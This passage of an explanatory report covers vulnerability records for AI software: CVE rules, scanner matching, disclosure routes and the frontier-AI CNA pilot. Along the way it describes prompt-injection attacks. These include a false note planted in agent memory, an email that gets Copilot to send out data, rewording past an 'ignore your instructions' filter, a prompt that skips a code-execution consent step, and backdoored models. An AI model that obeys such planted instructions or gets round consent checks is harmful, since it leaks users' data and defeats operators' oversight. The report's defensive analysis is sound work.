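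Stolen keys still work after the upgrade because the provider, not Ruflo, decides whether to accept them. The team should revoke the old keys at once but create new ones only after rebuilding the server, since an attacker who still had access could read the new ones too.

An agent's memory, the stored text that the software adds to later prompts, is harder to repair. If an attacker had saved a note that all supplier invoices must also go to a certain address, the patched program would still load it, and the model might follow it weeks later. Rebuilding the container from a clean image, which SC Media also recommends, removes altered programs. But operators often keep the memory in a database or storage volume outside the image, and the new container will load it from there.

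SC Media calls this a new class of risk, although attackers have long left hidden accounts and scheduled tasks that survive a patch. A false note is harder to find than those because it can look just like a genuine one and contains no malware for a scanner to detect. The safest repair is to restore the memory from a backup made before the server was open to attackers. Without such a backup, someone has to read every entry or delete them all.

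The clean-up matters whenever an attacker could have got in, even without proof of a break-in. If the server was reachable and the logs are missing or incomplete, the team should assume that the keys were stolen.

### Five matches and five decisions

Suppose the help-desk team has five alerts. Besides the original three programs, the team uses Ray to run vLLM on two machines. It also has a hosted agent from Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and a test copy of Ruflo that somebody started with the default Docker settings.

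| Match | Genuine? | Code present and reachable? | Exposed by configuration? | Exploited? | Harm left after a fix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite 3.41.0, CVE-2026-51302 | no | | | | |
| vLLM 0.12.0, GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj | yes | present, but reachable only with prompt embeddings on | no, they are off | no data | none expected |
| Azure AI Foundry, CVE-2026-35435 | yes | only Microsoft can check | Microsoft runs the service | CISA recorded none in May | unlikely |
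| Ray 2.40.0, CVE-2023-48022 | yes, though disputed | yes | yes, to the whole office network | yes, elsewhere | possibly |
| Ruflo before 3.16.3, CVE-2026-59726 | yes | yes | yes, to the internet | unknown | stolen keys, altered memory |

The team closes the SQLite alert and saves a link to the rejected record. NVD's *CVE-2026-51302 Detail* (2026) preserves the 27 July version of the entry, which has a plausible description of the flaw, so a scanner with an old copy of the data may raise the same alert again.

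vLLM can wait for the next regular upgrade, to 0.13.0 or later. EPSS and KEV can't help with an advisory that has no CVE ID, so the decision rests on the setting. The team checks that prompt embeddings are off in the running server, writes this down as the reason for the delay, and makes sure that nobody turns them on before the upgrade.

CIRCL's *CVE-2026-35435 (GCVE-0-2026-35435)* (2026) tags the Azure AI Foundry flaw "Exclusively Hosted Service", which means only Microsoft can fix it and the team has nothing to install. The team checks Microsoft's notice to confirm that the flaw has been fixed, searches the agent's logs for actions nobody requested, and closes the alert.

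The team starts work on Ray the same day. It first blocks access to the Jobs API from the office network, which takes minutes, and looks for jobs that nobody recognises. It then upgrades to 2.52.0 or later and sets `RAY_AUTH_MODE=token`, because the upgrade alone may leave the API without a login. If the team finds an unknown job, it treats the cluster as compromised and replaces the keys stored there.

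The team handles Ruflo first of the five. They take it offline, keep a copy of the disk and logs for investigation, and revoke every key the server could read. Because this was only a test copy, they delete the memory instead of auditing it. Anyone who still needs Ruflo can redeploy it from a clean image of 3.16.3 or later, with new keys and no access from the internet.

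## Deciding whether an AI flaw qualifies for a CVE

The argument over Ray was about whether running code without a login is a flaw or a feature. Such arguments are common with AI software because the problem may come from a model whose output nobody can fully predict. They also affect which flaws operators see, since a scanner that relies on CVE records can't report a flaw to which no CNA has assigned a CVE ID.

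### The CVE Program's rules

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in effect since 25 August, define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that let someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy".

A flaw can therefore qualify even if nobody can identify a faulty line of code, but the policy has to concern security. The help-desk assistant has a defect if it gives an employee the wrong delivery date, but it may have a vulnerability if it shows them a colleague's home address.

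These are the rules that matter most for AI software:

| Situation | What a CNA does |
|---|---|
| The product uses AI | must not decide on that basis alone |
| The behaviour has no security impact | should not count it |
| A default setting is insecure | should count it, but may exempt a well-documented and widely known default |
| An attacker gets past an imperfect detection method | should not count it, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its code has a specific flaw |
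| Someone writes general-purpose malicious code | must not count it |
| Someone modifies a product to make it malicious | may count it |
| The CNA can't decide after a good-faith effort | should assign a CVE ID |

The last rule favours assigning a CVE ID so that people can discuss the problem, whatever they decide to call it. The CVE Program gives stricter guidance to AI companies that find flaws in other people's software. It advises against a CVE ID if untrusted input can reach the code only in an installation that is unsupported or has little real-world relevance.

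### What the AI working group has advised

The rule against treating AI as a special case dates from 2024. The CVE Program (2024) summarized it in its notes from that year's CNA workshop as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!" An AI working group formed that August had to work out what the rule meant in practice. It surveyed its members on which cases deserved a CVE ID and got "surprisingly mixed results", according to the CVE Program's minutes for January 2025.

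The group's guidance came out as a blog post on 18 February 2025 (CVE Program, 2025). In October, the group showed the CVE Board a draft playbook for organisations that release AI products, but the playbook doesn't seem to have been published since. CWE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, last updated in April 2026, cites the February post, so the post is probably still the latest published version of the guidance.

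The draft playbook covers prompt injection and model files that run code when a program loads them. The CVE Program's October minutes record the group's view that most problems arise in applications that use models, rather than in the models. For a malicious model file, this suggests that the flaw is in the program that loads it.

Keller's *No CVE, no problem*, a post for the security company Zafran, gives a second-hand account of the group's more specific test for prompt injection. By that account, an attack that only gets past a detection method generally doesn't qualify for a CVE, but one that exposes personal data or reveals hidden functions can.

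Suppose the help-desk company filters out messages containing "ignore your instructions", and an attacker gets past the filter by rewording the message. The filter can't catch every wording, so the bypass alone wouldn't get a CVE ID. But if the reworded message made the assistant send out the purchasing records, the leak could qualify. This test fits the rule on imperfect detection, which makes Keller's account more believable.

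The minutes contain no similar test for a flaw in the model itself, and the CWE catalogue doesn't provide one either. The catalogue has four weakness types specific to AI, including CWE-1427 for prompt injection, but a weakness type doesn't determine whether a particular case is a vulnerability. According to CWE's own notes, it's still hard to separate attacks on AI from the weaknesses that make them possible.

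### Should a model have its own CVE?

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that it almost never should. A model's weights are a file of numbers, which does nothing until a framework loads it. NVIDIA therefore places the fault for most attacks elsewhere:

- If someone copies a model by sending it a large number of queries, the service should have limited access or returned less detail.
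- If a model repeats private records from its training data, the operator should have used privacy techniques or monitored the queries.
- If a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's restrictions) produces forbidden content, the application failed to detect or contain it.
- If a model file runs code when opened, the fault is in the framework or the file format.

The post compares these attacks to blind SQL injection, where an attacker extracts data bit by bit from a database through a carelessly written application. The database works as designed, so the application gets the CVE.

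For any CVE proposed for a model, NVIDIA would ask whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that a CVE number would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is nearly always no. Its one possible exception is a model with a backdoor, which an attacker creates by poisoning the training data so that a hidden trigger changes the model's behaviour.

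The second question is useful to anyone who runs a scanner. If a record covered a weakness found in every language model, the scanner would flag every model in the inventory, and no upgrade would clear the alerts.

But under the CVE rules, a problem doesn't have to be unique to one product, and CNAs are supposed to assign IDs whether or not a fix exists. The rules also allow for changing standards. For example, sending data in plain text became a recognised vulnerability in some products as attitudes shifted. If most models learned to ignore instructions hidden in documents, and one release then lost that ability, a record with the model's name, the affected release and the fixed one would be useful to operators, even though the weights were "working as trained". The SQL comparison is also limited, because developers can reliably separate a database query from the data in it but have no equally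 reliable way to separate instructions from data in a prompt. The application's developer may therefore be unable to fix the problem completely.

Klein and Nygate (2026), writing on behalf of the security company Palo Alto Networks in *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, argue for wider coverage. They object that the CVE Program catalogues vulnerabilities but not harmful components such as backdoored models and poisoned datasets, which can cause damage that stays hidden for a long time. They want to extend the existing system instead of starting a new one, because companies already use it. They cite the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which encourages people to share AI vulnerabilities through existing channels.

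The gap is smaller than Klein and Nygate suggest. The rules already let a CNA assign a CVE ID to a product that someone has modified to be malicious, which could include a tampered copy of a well-known model. Other databases track malicious packages, as OSV did for LiteLLM. Poisoned datasets are harder to match, because a scanner could find one only if the inventory listed the datasets used for each model. Most of the AI bills of materials that Erfan and colleagues generated listed no datasets. Klein and Nygate don't propose a way to name datasets or to record which models used them.

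NVIDIA and Palo Alto agree more about backdoored models than their papers' titles suggest, since NVIDIA's exception is one of Palo Alto's main examples. Covering these models is also the easiest extension for a scanner to use, because a record could give the hash of the bad weights file and the scanner could compare it with the hash in the inventory, without interpreting a version number.

A third option is a separate system for flaws in models. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) argues that the usual process fits these flaws poorly because a claim about a model has to meet a statistical threshold, and because many complaints concern bias or trustworthiness instead of security. For example, a jailbreak might work in three attempts out of a thousand. Someone would have to decide whether that rate is high enough to count as a flaw, and a list of affected versions can't record the rate.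 A separate system would suit such findings better, but ordinary package scanners wouldn't read it unless their makers added support.

### Security policies that exclude prompt injection

Some projects settle the question in advance in their security policies. LlamaIndex, a framework that connects language models to documents, excludes prompt injection, according to northecho-dev's *What I Learned Auditing 9 AI Agent Frameworks* (dated April 2025 but probably from 2026, since it discusses OpenClaw). Christopher Lusk, the security researcher who wrote it, considers the exclusion reasonable. A framework's maintainers don't train the model, and they can't choose which documents and tools a developer gives it. Without the exclusion, they could receive a new report for every prompt injection that works.

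In Lusk's own experiment, the LlamaIndex maintainers' choices clearly affected whether an attack worked. He put one document with hidden instructions among harmless ones in a LlamaIndex search index and measured how often an agent picked the wrong tool. With a component that passes the raw text to the agent, explicit instructions misdirected it in 50 to 83 per cent of trials. With another LlamaIndex component, which summarises the text first, the poisoned document had no measurable effect. The test used one local model, and a better attack might survive the summary. Lusk found no documentation of this difference between the components.

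An exclusion also goes too far if it covers flaws in the framework's own checks. Amazon's Strands Agents Tools asks a person for consent before it runs Python code. In versions before 0.8.5, a crafted prompt could pass a setting through another tool and skip the consent step, according to the record of CVE-2026-78379 in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*. The attack begins with a prompt, but the fix is an ordinary code change. If a maintainer rejected every report that mentioned prompt injection, this flaw would be excluded and users' scanners would miss it.

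OpenAI (2025) similarly excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses from its CVE policy and directs them to separate reporting channels. It also generally doesn't reserve CVE IDs for flaws on its own servers, even if the flaws are conventional.

A supplier's policy doesn't bind the whole CVE Program. In January 2026 the Board discussed a case in which a supplier that was also a CNA didn't at first consider a reported problem a vulnerability. After a dispute, another CNA published the record, according to the CVE Program's minutes, which omit the names. If a supplier's policy excludes a flaw, a CVE record is therefore less likely and will probably come later, but it is still possible.

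### How often the model is part of the flaw

NVIDIA's argument and the exclusions both depend partly on how many recorded flaws involve a model's behaviour. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, presented at the AISec workshop, Maugeri (2025) used AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. The agents worked in an "actor-critic" arrangement, where one agent proposes a label and another checks it.

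| Category | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional flaws in the AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI, meaning attacks on a model's behaviour or data | 0.52% | 670 |
| Not related to AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |

The numbers in the last column are calculated from the percentages. Maugeri's abstract gives no error rate, which matters a great deal for categories this small. If the agents had wrongly labelled one in 200 of the unrelated records as adversarial AI, they would have added 630 false cases, nearly as many as the category contains. Maugeri found that records of adversarial flaws began to increase in 2024, and labelling errors would affect this trend less if the error rate stayed steady. Some types of attack in NIST's list of adversarial AI threats were still rare.

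Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, used people instead. They started with 230 open-source projects from Huntr, a site that pays for reports of flaws in AI software. Searches of NVD, GitHub's database and OSV produced 2,888 flaws after the removal of duplicates. Five security researchers then labelled each one independently and discussed their disagreements. The resulting dataset, LiLCVE, has 116 flaws under two definitions:

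- An *LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability* is one that the action of a language model triggers. The model might write code that the program runs, choose a tool, or produce output that the program handles unsafely. There are 41 of these.
- An *LLM-ecosystem vulnerability* is in a system that uses a language model, but the model's action doesn't trigger it. There are 75.

The vLLM embedding flaw would fall under the second definition because the damage happens while the server loads the tensor, before the model processes anything.

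In 20 of the 41 cases, the program ran code or an expression that the model had written. Seven cases involved database queries, seven tools or other agent actions, four the display of model output, and three the parsing of it. The oldest example named in the paper is CVE-2023-29374, in a part of LangChain that solved maths problems by running the model's answer. So CNAs were assigning CVE IDs to flaws that depend on prompt injection well before the working group existed, as long as there was software to fix.

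This supports NVIDIA's view of where records should go, but less strongly than it might seem, because Ma and colleagues searched for software projects in databases of software flaws and so were unlikely to find a record for a model alone. The 116 cases also aren't a good measure of how common each kind is. The reviewers classed the other 2,772 of the 2,888 flaws as unrelated to language models, a surprisingly high number for projects on an AI bug-bounty site, and they left unclear cases out of the 116.

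Of the 41 flaws, 21 had a critical severity score. Because there are so few cases, the 95 per cent interval for that share is wide, from about 37 to 66 per cent. The share is 15.5 percentage points higher than for LLM-ecosystem flaws and 30.3 higher than for conventional ones according to the abstract, but 28.8 and 35.1 points higher according to the results section. Model-triggered flaws are more severe by either set of figures, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

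Ma and colleagues also asked AI coding agents to repair the flaws. Most failed patches either stopped the attack but broke the program's normal functions, or kept those functions but didn't stop the attack. If human developers have the same trouble, more fixes for these flaws will probably be incomplete, so more records will list a fixed version that later turns out to be wrong.

### Four cases under the rules

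| Case | Does it qualify? | Result of a package scan |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, CVE-2025-32711 | yes | no alert, since there is no installed package |
| Semantic Kernel, CVE-2026-25592 | yes | an alert for affected versions |
| A jailbroken model | usually not | no alert |
| A malicious model file | the loader's flaw does, the file usually doesn't | an alert for the loader, none for the file |

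**Microsoft 365 Copilot.** An attacker could email an employee hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could read the email and send internal data to the attacker. The attack had to get past Microsoft's prompt injection filter. That bypass wouldn't qualify for a CVE on its own, but the loss of confidential data does. As with the Azure AI Foundry flaw, customers have nothing to install, but the CVE record helps those investigating past leaks. Under OpenAI's policy, a similar flaw in ChatGPT probably wouldn't get a CVE, so a customer who compared the two companies by CVE count could wrongly conclude that Microsoft's product was less safe.

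**Semantic Kernel** is Microsoft's framework for building agents. Its .NET version had a plug-in that could save a file to the host computer without properly checking the location, and an attacker could use prompt injection to influence the model's choice of location. The flaw is the missing check rather than the prompt injection, and it is in a package with version numbers, so this is the easiest of the four cases for both a CNA and a scanner to handle. A team whose scanner hid everything labelled "prompt injection" would miss a useful alert.

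Suppose someone jailbreaks the model behind the help-desk assistant and gets it to write an insulting poem. This breaks the company's content policy but gives the attacker no access or data. The rule on imperfect detection would probably exclude an ordinary jailbreak like this, even if the model's refusals counted as a security policy. One could argue that they do, especially if they are meant to stop the model from helping with cyberattacks. If the jailbreak made the assistant cancel other people's orders, the CNA should look at why the purchasing server accepted the request.

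In September 2026 the security company HiddenLayer published CVE-2026-79721, a flaw in MLflow, a program for managing models. According to HiddenLayer's *AI Security Advisory*, a malicious model could run code when MLflow loaded it. The CVE record is for MLflow, so a scanner flags the vulnerable program even on a machine that has never held a malicious file.

But if the loader's documentation already warns that it runs code from the file, as Python's does for pickle, a CNA may decide that the loader works as intended, and neither the loader nor the file gets a CVE ID. The operator then has to use a safer format or a tool that inspects model files. Some scanner makers assign their own identifiers to some of the problems that lack CVE IDs. Mend's *Risks in AI Models* describes the prefix WS for flaws that may not have a CVE yet and MSC for malicious packages. Such alerts are useful, but other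 companies' scanners won't recognise the identifiers.

### The dispute over MCP's local-launch design

An agent's software starts a local MCP server by running a command from its configuration, such as `npx -y example-server`, and communicates with the server over standard input and output ("stdio"). If a product lets outsiders edit that configuration, perhaps through a web page for adding tools, they can replace the command with their own.

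In April 2026 this became a dispute over whether the protocol itself was vulnerable. Intelligibberish's *AI Security Roundup* (2026) calls the issue a design-level vulnerability and says the protocol's maintainer declined responsibility for fixing it. Several downstream products that used the design received CVEs.

Under the CVE rules, when a flaw arises from a shared specification, a single CVE ID covers the specification if there is no secure way to use it. If there is a secure way, each vulnerable implementation gets its own ID. If the CNA isn't sure, it should assign separate IDs.

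A secure way does exist here, because a product can run only commands that an administrator has approved and keep everyone else away from the configuration. The rules therefore call for separate CVEs for the products that failed to do this. The missing check is in the product that accepted a command from a stranger, not in the official MCP toolkit that many products share. The toolkit starts the program it is told to start, as many ordinary programming libraries do. Critics of the design could cite the rule requiring a single ID when products share vulnerable code, but that rule doesn't apply because the shared code isn't the vulnerable part. The critics still have a good practical point, because a safer default in the toolkit could prevent the same mistake in many products at once, with or without a CVE.

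The two approaches would give a scanner very different results:

| Installed software | Separate CVEs | One CVE for the toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| Product with the flaw and its own record | alert | alert |
| Product with the same flaw that nobody has reported | no alert | alert |
| Product that runs only approved commands | no alert | false alarm |

With separate records, the help-desk team can't treat a clean scan as evidence that its agent handles these commands safely. The team should list every command the agent's configuration can start and check who can change that configuration. The check should include the agent itself, because if it can edit its own configuration, it could add a command after reading a hostile document.

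## Reporting a new flaw: who receives it and who assigns the CVE

Suppose the help-desk team reads the code of its purchasing server, `example-server` 1.4.2, and finds that a crafted order number makes the server return any file on the machine. No database lists the flaw yet, so the team has to report it.

### The reporter's route

The team first reads the project's security policy, usually `SECURITY.md` in the source repository. It should list a private contact and the kinds of problems the maintainers treat as vulnerabilities. Before writing to them, the team checks that the newest release still has the flaw and that the faulty code belongs to the project rather than a dependency.

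The report should be private. Many projects on GitHub have a form that only the reporter and the maintainers can read, and others give an email address. If there is neither, the team can open a public issue asking for a private contact, without describing the flaw. Huntr, which pays for reports of AI flaws, asks in its *Participation Guidelines* for a concise report with a working demonstration and the exact way the reporter deployed the software, including any extra arguments.

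In the first message, the team should ask who will assign the CVE ID. If two CNAs number the same flaw, one of them has to reject its record later, so it helps to go through the options in order:

| Situation | Who assigns the CVE ID |
|---|---|
| The supplier is a CNA, as NVIDIA and Microsoft are | the supplier |
| The project's policy names a CNA | that CNA |
| The project publishes advisories on GitHub | GitHub, when a maintainer requests an ID |
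| No other CNA covers the project | a CNA of last resort, such as MITRE |

The reporter can also save everyone work by testing which versions have the flaw. If `example-server` has 16 releases and the attack works on the newest, the reporter can next test a release from the middle of the list. If the attack works there, the flaw began in that release or earlier; otherwise, it began later. Each test halves the possibilities, so four tests find the first affected release.

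This shortcut assumes that the flaw stayed in every release after it appeared. A project with two maintained series, like `langchain-core` 0.3 and 1.x, needs a separate search in each. An attack can fail on a vulnerable old release because the attack needs small changes to work there, so somebody should read the old code before calling that release safe.

The team can then report that `pkg:npm/example-server` is affected from 1.2.0 to at least 1.4.2. When the maintainers have a fix, the team runs the attack again with the vulnerable feature switched on. Testing with the feature on would have shown that vLLM's fix was incomplete, because it only turned prompt embeddings off by default.

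If nobody answers, the team sends a reminder, tries the contact on the package's registry page, and then goes to an outside coordinator. The team should record the date of each attempt, because the coordinator will want those dates.

### What four projects' policies offer

In July 2026 the US National Security Agency, CISA and agencies in Japan and the Netherlands published advice for organisations that receive vulnerability reports (announced in NSA, 2026). According to CPO Magazine, the agencies recommend that these organisations clearly define a reporting path, explain how they credit researchers, and offer a "safe harbour", an assurance that researchers who act in good faith won't face action under hacking laws.

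The policies of four AI projects, as they stood in 2025, differed even on the basics:

| Project | Private contact | Scope | Promised response | CVE ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | GitHub form | flaws in vLLM, with a separate guide to what operators must secure themselves | no fixed time | GitHub, for the embedding flaw |
| LangChain | Huntr | the main packages, but not `langchain-experimental` | Huntr's deadlines | Huntr, and later GitHub |
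| llama.cpp | GitHub form | excludes risks it leaves to users, such as running untrusted models | reasonable effort by volunteers | GitHub, for several past flaws |
| Ollama | email | not defined | no fixed time | not stated; Huntr and MITRE assigned some |

Projects edit these files with little notice, so a reporter should read the current version before submitting. The LangChain row is out of date because Huntr no longer takes such reports.

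When a policy gives no response time, a reporter can't tell a slow project from an abandoned one and has to decide when to escalate. Ollama's policy left the reporter the most to arrange, because it didn't specify what was in scope or who would assign the CVE ID. Many policies also exclude prompt injection, so a report of an attack that begins with a malicious prompt should identify the missing check in the code.

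### Huntr, from 2023 to 2026

Huntr began as a bug bounty site for all kinds of open-source software. According to Ayala and Garcia (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories*, the security company Protect AI bought the site in mid-2023, restricted it to AI projects and raised its payments. Huntr paid researchers for valid reports and maintainers for fixes.

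Maintainers had 31 days to respond to a report from Huntr, and Huntr's staff would judge an unanswered one within 45 days. If the flaw was real, Huntr could assign a CVE ID itself. It generally respected a maintainer's wish not to have a public CVE, but reserved the right to overrule them if a flaw put many users at significant risk.

Huntr's rules excluded some flaws. It usually marked a report as merely informational if a local library loaded pickle files, unless the library had a built-in server through which remote users could upload them. That distinction seems fair, but a scanner won't warn an operator who builds a server around such a local library.

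Palo Alto Networks took over Huntr in July 2025 and closed its open-source programme a year later. According to Huntr's FAQ, the programme stopped accepting reports on 30 June 2026 and locked existing ones on 31 July. Researchers and maintainers could read their old reports until 30 August, with no guarantee of access after the end of October.

Huntr promised to process as many waiting reports as it could before the lock. It said it would keep the rest private, do no further work on them and pay no more bounties. A researcher with a frozen report has to send it to the project again by another route. Otherwise, there may never be a record of the flaw for a scanner to match. The number of frozen reports is unknown.

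Huntr has replaced the old service with competitions in which people attack AI agents in environments it controls, and it pays cash prizes by leaderboard position. Its programme for flaws in model file formats remains open. Huntr says a major reason for the change was to spare maintainers from sorting through its reports. But maintainers have also lost people who would check a report when the maintainers had no time, and GitHub's advisory form, which Huntr recommends instead, doesn't provide that help. A successful attack on a competition agent also may not reveal a flaw in any package that people have installed.

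### Did AI projects fix fewer of their flaws?

While Huntr was still taking reports, Ayala and Garcia collected 6,427 of them for a poster at the 2025 IEEE security symposium. They compared reports about AI projects with reports about other open-source software:

| | AI projects | Other projects |
|---|---|---|
| Period of the reports | September 2023 to February 2025 | September 2021 to September 2023 |
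| Flaws fixed | 50.5% | 99.7% |

Ayala and Garcia take the gap as a sign that AI flaws are more complex to fix, but the age of the reports may also explain it. The newest non-AI report was about 17 months old when the collection ended, while some AI reports were only weeks or months old, so their maintainers had much less time to fix them. Huntr also changed owners and rules in between. If it rarely published unfixed reports in the earlier period, that practice would produce a fix rate close to 100 per cent for non-AI reports. The poster doesn't address this. It also gives the unfixed non-AI share as 0.03 per cent in its display, while the main text implies 0.3 per cent.

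Reviews of AI reports took 85.7 days on average, and 81.5 per cent took between one and three months. Huntr automatically queued reports for publication after 90 days, so the average probably reflects that schedule more than how quickly maintainers worked.

About 72 per cent of the AI flaws were high or critical in severity, which is less surprising given that Huntr asked researchers for flaws with real impact on many users. The most common type was path traversal, at 11.3 per cent.

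The poster's most useful result for matching is that 44.4 per cent of the CVE IDs assigned to AI flaws were missing from NVD. The poster partly blames NIST for halting "CVE ingestion" in 2024. That is doubtful, because NVD fell behind on enriching CVE records, not on copying them. More likely, many of the IDs appeared in Huntr's reports before their CVE records were published. The CVE Program calls such an ID "reserved but public", and its Board sent a policy on these cases to a vote, according to the program's August 2026 minutes. A reporter should therefore look up their CVE ID after publication and ask the CNA if no record appears.

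### CERT/CC and the CrewAI notice

With Huntr gone, a reporter who can't reach a project's maintainers can still report the flaw to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC contacts the maintainers, brings them and the reporter into a private case, and helps them agree on a publication date. It can publish a notice even if the maintainers never reply. It is also a CNA, so it can assign CVE IDs when no better-suited CNA does.

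CERT/CC identifies its notices by "VU" numbers, and one notice can cover several flaws with separate CVE IDs. VU#221883, for example, concerns flaws in the agent framework CrewAI. Package scanners generally don't search by VU number, so an operator who hears of VU#221883 has to get the CVE IDs from the notice and use them to look up the affected versions.

CERT/CC coordinates a report but can't repair the software. If the maintainers have no fix, CERT/CC's notice may be the best public source of advice on which features to disable. The notice is worth reading even after a scanner has found the CVE record, because the record often has only a sentence or two on workarounds.

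### One researcher's experience with nine frameworks

Christopher Lusk, who ran the LlamaIndex experiment on prompt injection, also spent about a month looking for flaws in nine agent frameworks. He would find a security check in one part of the code, then look for ways to reach the same data without it. For instance, a visual editor might reject an unsafe address that the program behind it accepts through its API. He reproduced each finding at least three times before reporting it.

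northecho-dev gives these results for his 18 advisories:

| Outcome | Advisories |
|---|---|
| Accepted and patched | 6 |
| Closed as disputed or by design | 2 |
| Still under private disclosure | 7 |
| Not accounted for | 3 |

OpenClaw's maintainers patched three of the flaws within hours. The maintainers of LangGraph, a framework from LangChain's developers, closed a report because they considered the behaviour intentional. Lusk disagreed at first but later understood their reasoning.

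Six of the eight decided reports succeeded, but eight is far too few to estimate how AI projects usually respond. Cases with maintainers who answer quickly are settled first, so the ten remaining reports may turn out worse. Lusk describes himself as fairly new to security research and says some of his demonstrations needed revision, which could also have slowed the process.

Lusk found nothing to report in CrewAI or in IronClaw, a version of OpenClaw's design written in Rust. The CERT/CC notice shows that a framework can still have flaws when one person finds none. Lusk thinks Rust helped IronClaw avoid the flaws he had found in OpenClaw, but permission checks can be missing in any language, so the care IronClaw's developers took may have helped more.

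### The CVE pilot for frontier AI companies

Lusk worked alone, but companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI can search thousands of projects with their own models. In April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads CISA's vulnerability coordination, said such companies should be better represented in the CVE Program (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*, 2026). By August, Anthropic and OpenAI had received temporary CNA status (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). The status is part of a pilot that lets selected companies assign CVE IDs to flaws they discover with their own models (GovExec, *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, 2026).

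The terms are in the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*. Before assigning an ID, the company has to check whether another CNA should do it:

| Where the company finds a flaw | What it has to do |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | leave the CVE ID to NVIDIA, which is a CNA |
| a project whose policy names another CNA | work with that CNA, unless restrictive terms make this impossible |
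| `example-server`, which names no CNA | tell the maintainers they can choose one, then wait 72 hours |

After 72 hours, the company may assign the ID and publish the record itself if no other CNA has done so. A volunteer maintainer who receives a report on Friday evening therefore has only until Monday evening to choose a CNA. A project can protect itself by naming GitHub, or another CNA it works with, in its security policy.

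The 72 hours needn't lead to early publication. The pilot also requires companies to notify maintainers before going public and to limit how long attackers know of a flaw before it has a fix. The terms are most sensibly read as letting a company reserve the ID after three days and hold back the record until a fix is ready. They would be better if they stated this explicitly, since they permit both steps in a single phrase, "assign and publish".

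The record-quality rules address several failures that cause scanners to miss flaws. The company must supply evidence that others can reproduce, have a person validate the finding, give complete CWE types and list ranges of released versions. It should also offer a fix where feasible, unless the maintainers have said they don't want one. These duties exceed an ordinary CNA's and might have prevented the invented SQLite records.

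The rule for naming products is weaker. It requires a link to a repository or a download but not a package URL (purl), so a record for a flaw in `langchain-core` could still link only to LangChain's shared repository.

The pilot recommends that companies test products with unresponsive suppliers, no CNA of their own or a discontinued bug bounty, but they can choose other products. Many of the AI projects that Huntr used to cover are in the last group.

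### What people said at the July conference

The CVE Program held an online conference on AI-enabled vulnerability discovery on 30 July 2026, when the pilot was still new. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered. According to the CVE Program's notes (2026), many participants reported much more work, and some described at least ten times as many reports. About half of those polled handle incoming reports, so they would notice an increase first. The organisers treated the poll as a trial run for a broader survey.

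Participants disagreed about report quality. Several found that obviously bad AI-written reports were disappearing, but that the new ones could look professional and still be wrong. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Madison Ficorilli of GitHub said at another conference a week later that reports had become mostly valid since the spring, but that the bad ones were now so convincing that a maintainer might just fix the supposed bug to save time. By then, GitHub had published more than 7,000 CVE IDs in 2026, compared with 2,903 in all of 2025.

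Speakers for open-source projects wanted shorter reports with more evidence. Stig Palmquist, from the archive of Perl software, said long AI-written submissions made real flaws harder to assess. He and Christopher Robinson of the Linux Foundation asked for demonstrations, tests and proposed patches. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA said models tend to exaggerate severity when asked for a score, but do better when they answer each CVSS question separately. Reporters who draft with a model could easily have it answer the questions that way.

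Deana O'Meara, also of NVIDIA, said a project's `SECURITY.md` can give AI tools the context they need to avoid false reports. That gives small projects a second reason to write a clear one. Jessy Ayala, who co-wrote the Huntr poster, presented MINT, a tool that checks whether the files and functions in a report exist. That check would have caught some of the invented SQLite flaws. MINT also compares the report's claims with the project's policy, but a person still makes the decision.

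Daniel Larson of CISA said that AI tools find flaws in abandoned projects and obscure dependencies, where nobody is clearly responsible for assigning a CVE ID, and that CNAs of last resort then have to decide on incomplete information. Suppliers who could confirm the flaw may be too busy to answer. This makes it more important for reporters to include a tested version range in their first message, since there may be nobody else to work it out.

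The CVE Program's Board discussed a CNA that had put several flaws in a single CVE record, and participants generally favoured keeping one record for each flaw. Separate records make the volume harder to handle, but they are better for scanners because flaws combined in one record can have different affected versions.

### Results so far

The pilot is to run for six months before a formal review, so conclusions are unlikely before early 2027. In August the Board reaffirmed that the pilot operates within the existing CNA rules and decided to set up a small group to look at scope, duplicate findings and credit for discoveries, according to the CVE Program's minutes.

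The nearest thing to early data is the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) keeps on all the open-source flaws its models have found. It covers findings since November 2025, well before the pilot, and includes CVE IDs that other CNAs assigned. On 2 November 2026 it showed:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid by those firms | 6,009 |
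| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without the same review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of what they reviewed, a very good rate for automated findings. That figure includes real bugs that maintainers may decline to fix, and it can't be applied to the 3,225 reports that skipped the review. Anthropic sends some reports unreviewed because maintainers ask for them. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes OSS Scanner, an opt-in channel for these reports. It suits a project with somebody free to check the results, but would burden one that is already behind.

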